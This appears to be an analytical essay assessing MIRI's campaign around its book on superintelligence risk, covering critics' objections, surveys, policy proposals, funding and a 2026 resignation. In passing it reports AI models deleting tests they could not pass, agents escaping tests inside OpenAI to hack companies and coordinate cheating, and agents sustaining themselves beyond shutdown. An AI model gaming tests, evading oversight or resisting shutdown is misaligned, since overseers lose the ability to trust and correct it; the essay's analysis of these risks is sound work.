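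*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review for Asterisk magazine, argued that people will have more than one shot if AI progress is continuous. Collier objected that the book's case depends on AI leaping rapidly from below human ability to far above it, an idea she said it covers in two sentences. Barnett and colleagues agreed, and gave Microsoft as an example of something between harmless and all-powerful, because it would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to go through a long middle stage in which developers can find and correct problems, and they say this has already worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

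MIRI researcher Max Harms replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He wrote that the book's authors deliberately limited Sable's ability to improve itself until after it had disempowered humanity, so that the story would not need a sudden leap. Collier had also taken MIRI to assume a single dominant AI, and Harms quoted the supplement, which calls that question "a hard call". He agreed that studying weaker systems is useful, but compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid with spacecraft that have worked before, where past experience helps but there is still only one attempt. In the discussion of Harms's reply, Collier withdrew some of her wording about an explosive takeoff but maintained that the book makes no sense without a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

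Yudkowsky made his own version of the argument under *The Problem*, comparing AI to a dragon raised in a city. Everything you learn from the baby has to hold for the adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. His opponent accepted that no plan removes all the risk, but pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference between two situations is not enough to make failure likely. One has to say which difference matters and why. The opponent granted one worrying case, an AI that already works against its makers and behaves well only until it has a chance to win.

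Yudkowsky answered that current methods were already failing, since Claude Sonnet was deleting tests it could not pass, and that nobody had stopped to fix this before building something stronger. That is a good reply to people who count on companies to use the middle stage well, but it doesn't show that the stage would be too short or too different to be useful. By the end, the two sides were much closer than "one shot" and "many shots" suggest. They disagreed mainly about how often a fix that works on one generation of models fails on the next, which researchers can measure, at least until a failure would be fatal.

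### The policy step

The fifth step in MIRI's argument is that governments can still prevent the disaster by halting progress toward superintelligence worldwide. As a first measure, MIRI asks for the off switch, which would require tracking the relevant hardware and restricting advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who do not accept the rest of its case, because governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as widespread AI-written misinformation during an epidemic.

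At least one such reader responded as MIRI hoped. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, called the explainer a "mostly good introduction" and strongly supported the off switch, but partly disagreed with a long halt on the grounds that it would be expensive and risky. Collier criticised the book's proposal to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She wrote that mainstream safety organisations think such policies would be impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that eight such chips cost over $200,000, that few people own them, and that existing AI tools could stay in use. He has the stronger argument on the narrow point about present harm, though a halt would also give up whatever the next systems might have contributed.

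MIRI has also drafted a sample treaty, meant to show that a worldwide halt is possible. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), of the governance scenarios MIRI had studied, only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That conclusion depends on the first four steps, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

### Clear to whom

Reviewers disagreed about how clear the book was, and their views on its clarity did not simply follow from whether they thought it was true. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the writing clear and compelling, but in a promotional endorsement, which publishers print only when it is favourable. Kraus found the prose persuasive and accurately restated the whole argument for readers of a law and security site, but judged the thesis unproven. Collier thought the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly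 less coherent", and advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. Barnett and colleagues complained that it used parables in place of clearly stated premises. Transformer's *Book Review* said it was not the masterpiece that might have jolted people awake.

The stories and comparisons probably explain much of this disagreement. They make it easy to grasp what MIRI thinks will happen, but harder to find the premise that a critic would need to attack. *The Problem* uses numbered steps, which make its premises easier to find. Almost all these reviewers already knew the field, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the book would strike the newcomers for whom MIRI wrote. Collier said she couldn't guess whether such readers would find it convincing.

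Even sympathetic reviewers were mostly less confident than MIRI that the argument is true. Kraus called it premature for Yudkowsky to tell a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI, but added that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, reported that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book while being much less certain of its main premise. In The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the reviewer recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but granted that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A bad forecasting record is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it doesn't weaken the five steps of the argument.

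### Could anything count against it?

The most serious criticism is about whether the case can be checked. Barnett and colleagues argued that a theory about deep learning which makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable", and they compared the method to theology. They wrote that if friendly behaviour never counts as evidence of friendliness, one could equally suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Collier called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about present AI when these help their case and rely on pure reason when they don't. She noted that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand.

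One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that some dangers should not appear until systems are very capable, so their absence now proves little. This is a fair point but not a complete defence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite current misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, so good behaviour must make the theory at least slightly less likely.

How much weight a test result deserves depends on how likely each side thought it was. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model behaves well in a given test with probability 0.95 if MIRI is right and 0.99 if its critics are. One bad result multiplies the odds that MIRI is right by 0.05/0.01, or 5. One good result multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. MIRI can therefore reasonably give more weight to failures than to good behaviour. But a hundred independent good results would multiply the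 odds by about 0.016, which would be strong evidence against MIRI. MIRI could answer that the results are not independent, since the same training produced all of them. The tests that count would then be those in situations the training did not cover, so part of the theory could still be checked. MIRI would help outsiders by saying in advance which results of this kind would lower its estimate, and by how much.

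A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien recounted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This fits MIRI's second step well, because the agents treated restrictions as obstacles to get around. It does less to distinguish the two sides on the third step, because Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task, as one of the more plausible risks.

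The incidents also bear on Kraus's question about what will happen before superintelligence. He found it implausible that hardly anyone in Sable's story tests the system properly or suspects an AI when things go wrong. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not give even a partial explanation until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that matters were much worse than it had first implied. This makes the inattention in the story somewhat easier to believe, although people did find out about these incidents within months.

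## What effect the campaign had on public and political debate

By the end of 2026, far more people, including some US senators, had heard that AI might kill everyone than when MIRI shifted to public communication in 2024. It is much harder to show that they understood MIRI's argument or that they were paying attention because of MIRI.

### Reach

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Interviews with its authors, on programmes such as The Ezra Klein Show and Sam Harris's Making Sense, drew millions of views. MIRI gave no sales figures, but said producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Seven translations had been published by June 2026. The book's admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, which suggests MIRI had so far kept the subject from becoming partisan.

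A clip of Nate Soares spread widely on TikTok. Two of MIRI's staff gave interviews for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI considered this a good result for a documentary but well short of a "critical mass". MIRI did not make the film, so the ticket sales are better evidence of interest in the subject than in MIRI.

MIRI also reported that journalists now routinely mention rogue superintelligence and that strangers and friends seemed more aware of it. These are impressions, and in the same account, almost two years after making communication a priority, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

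Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. It used 300 participants from the survey site Prolific. In an earlier round 24 per cent counted as aware, and after the summer of 2026 34 per cent did, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. If both samples were about that size, chance alone would rarely produce such a rise, although people who take paid surveys are not a random sample of the country. The post suggests that faster AI progress and a "rogue AI summer" caused the rise, and does not credit any campaign.

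### Understanding and agreement

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed Americans before and after they saw a media item about AI risk. Those who read Yudkowsky's TIME article raised their average estimate of the risk of extinction by about 11 percentage points, the largest change for any item. The increase was about 9 points for reports from CNN and CNBC, and about 4 for a calmer TIME article co-written by the Observatory's director.

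This provides some evidence for bluntness, which Gretta Duleba did not offer when she defended the approach in 2024. The evidence is weak because the articles differed in much more than tone and the lead over CNN was small. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and an article that impressed them could still put off the officials MIRI most wants to reach.

Soares faced closer questioning about the book's argument at Harvard on March 11, 2026. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he spoke for about 13 minutes, beginning with a scenario in which mad scientists breed brilliant razor crabs and plan to give them control of robots, factories and weapons. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions.

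*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one band, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, but the mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

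The audience was unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About half of those in the hall did not complete both surveys, and there was no comparison group. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, and this speaker co-wrote the paper.

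Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares took the link between changed estimates and rising confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but it might also reflect Soares's skill as a speaker. The people who changed their minds most were probably the least able to check what he told them, and nobody asked them to restate a premise or name an objection. Nobody else seems to have published a test of whether people understand MIRI's material, so there is much less evidence about understanding than about agreement.

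Agreement may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that talking to people directly about extinction may be a poor way to mobilise them. It found little strong evidence that the May 2023 extinction statement or similar warnings had made the public more interested in regulating AI.

### Congress and the draft agreement

In late 2025 MIRI said that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It did not name them, and said it did not yet know how much action would follow. Yudkowsky and colleagues recalled that Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

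Congressman Brad Sherman also described the argument in a commencement speech at UCLA, which offers a rare look at how a legislator understood it. According to the text on his office's website, he told the graduates that AI might not care about anything and might remain a tool. He then said the book predicts that an AI that becomes self-aware and self-directed will find humanity "annoying and threatening" and dispatch it quickly. MIRI's argument requires only that an AI have a goal that people might get in the way of, not that it be self-aware or annoyed. Sherman therefore gave the right conclusion but got most of the reasoning wrong. One speech is weak evidence about Congress, but his misunderstanding matters because Duleba's plan depended on legislators understanding the problem.

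MIRI also gained access to officials elsewhere. Malo Bourgon testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee, and Aaron Scher, a researcher on MIRI's technical governance team, spoke on a panel for the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. According to Harvard Law School's notice for a second talk by Soares, *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), the book had been cited in the House of Lords as well as Congress.

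The governance team published a draft treaty for such audiences on November 18, 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without the risk of extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The draft has two main terms:

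- States would limit the scale of AI training, with thresholds in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.
- States would restrict certain kinds of AI research.

The limit on research addresses a gap that a LessWrong reader had pointed out to Duleba in 2024, since better algorithms can come from small test runs. It is also probably the harder term to enforce, because an idea doesn't require the many chips that a large training run does. In companion posts on its *MIRI TGT Blog*, the MIRI Technical Governance Team addressed the objections that members would cheat with secret projects and that some countries would refuse to join. It compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition. MIRI (2026) published a plainer summary the following May.

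No government had adopted anything like this by December 2026. On April 30, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and said there that Congress had had "no serious discussion" of it. Sanders shared MIRI's concern, so his complaint is good evidence that more than two years of campaigning had done little to change what the Senate worked on.

### Money and donors' questions

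In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that it raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match donations, gave $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave only 38 per cent of the $1.8 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

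MIRI had expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. At the end of 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time staff, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. The new money let it plan for more. But Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as all the fundraiser's individual donors combined, so the total reflects the confidence of very few people and doesn't show whether newcomers find MIRI's case clear.

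On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and suspected that there wasn't one because of secrecy. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that secrecy was not the main reason. The employee said MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual projects that each had a small chance of working, and accepted that donors who wanted a specific, measurable product should give less. The reader then asked which projects had been great successes and how MIRI could tell.

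The employee named the agent foundations research and the book. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing, and could offer little to help an outsider judge future projects. The answers were candid but did not explain how MIRI knew the book had worked.

### September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. His announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above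 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan to control superintelligence.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". According to SiliconANGLE, Sanders wrote that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. He also arranged a briefing for other senators. In March 2023, people in the White House briefing room had chuckled at a question about the same risk.

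*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's warning with similar earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", about a million people saw it in the first two days. Geoffrey Hinton, who is far more eminent than Coxon, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

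Coxon had some advantages as a messenger. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Giving up that money made it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares. A senior colleague still at the company then confirmed the substance of what he had said. MIRI cannot easily match this credibility, because it raises money by warning about AI. Still, Hinton had the same kind of credibility in 2023, and the response was much smaller.

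Events had changed more than the people delivering the message had. During the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission, according to Fortune (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

Americans had also turned against data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg cited polls showing that opposition first reached a majority in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in one survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity rates. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) compared the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground,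 and said the events of 2026 had dried it out.

Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg pointed to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to both true and false beliefs, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was right. It is also poor evidence that his audience agreed with him. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight but did not justify panic.

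### How much MIRI can claim

Nobody can separate the effects of messenger, events and luck in a single episode, but comparing Coxon with Sharma helps. They left the same company seven months apart, and Coxon's post reached roughly a hundred times as many people as Sharma's. MIRI's book had been on sale for almost five months when Sharma resigned. If the book had been enough to prepare the public, Sharma's warning should have spread further than it did, even allowing for its vaguer wording.

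MIRI played a small direct part in Coxon's decision to resign. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares advised him to consider organising his co-workers instead. Soares later said, "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The contact suggests that Coxon thought MIRI worth consulting. Hubinger had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. MIRI may therefore have influenced the people at the centre of the episode, but much of that influence probably came from research and writing it did before the campaign began.

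Other groups were campaigning too. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for the same prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 extinction statement. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of leading AI companies drew further attention to the risk by calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had already written in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. This option is close to the off switch MIRI had been requesting since 2024, although there is no sign that Anthropic took the idea from MIRI.

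There is much more evidence that MIRI was ready for a shift in opinion than that its work caused one. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, the news site Zeteo published Soares's side of a debate with the technology critic Paris Marx in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026). MIRI already had a book, a long online supplement and a draft treaty for anyone who wanted to know more. Bourgon had argued in January 2024 that the work would be useful if an accident changed people's minds, and this is roughly what happened.

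### Changes of approach

MIRI had begun to adjust its methods before September. At the end of 2025 it planned to write less new material, help others use its existing material, and respond faster to the news. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary seven days a week, the "wave" content that MIRI had been weak at producing in 2024.

AI StopWatch also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider the risk of extinction. This is fairly close to the gradual approach Soares had criticised, in which advocates begin with concerns they think are secondary. But MIRI is open about its reason for doing this and presents the commentary as its writers' honest opinions.

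After Coxon's resignation, MIRI said in a post titled "Meeting the moment" that the global conversation on AI had begun. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a policy statement by Scher, who wrote that the danger had only recently become known in the policy world. MIRI also updated a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance, which is relevant to the common objection that China would never agree to a halt.

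MIRI's spokesmen were no more diplomatic than before. In October Soares said he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing superintelligence. By early December MIRI had published another memo, which warned that AI agents would soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, so that a company or government could not simply shut them down. Duleba had said in 2023 that reporters kept asking why people couldn't just shut AI down.
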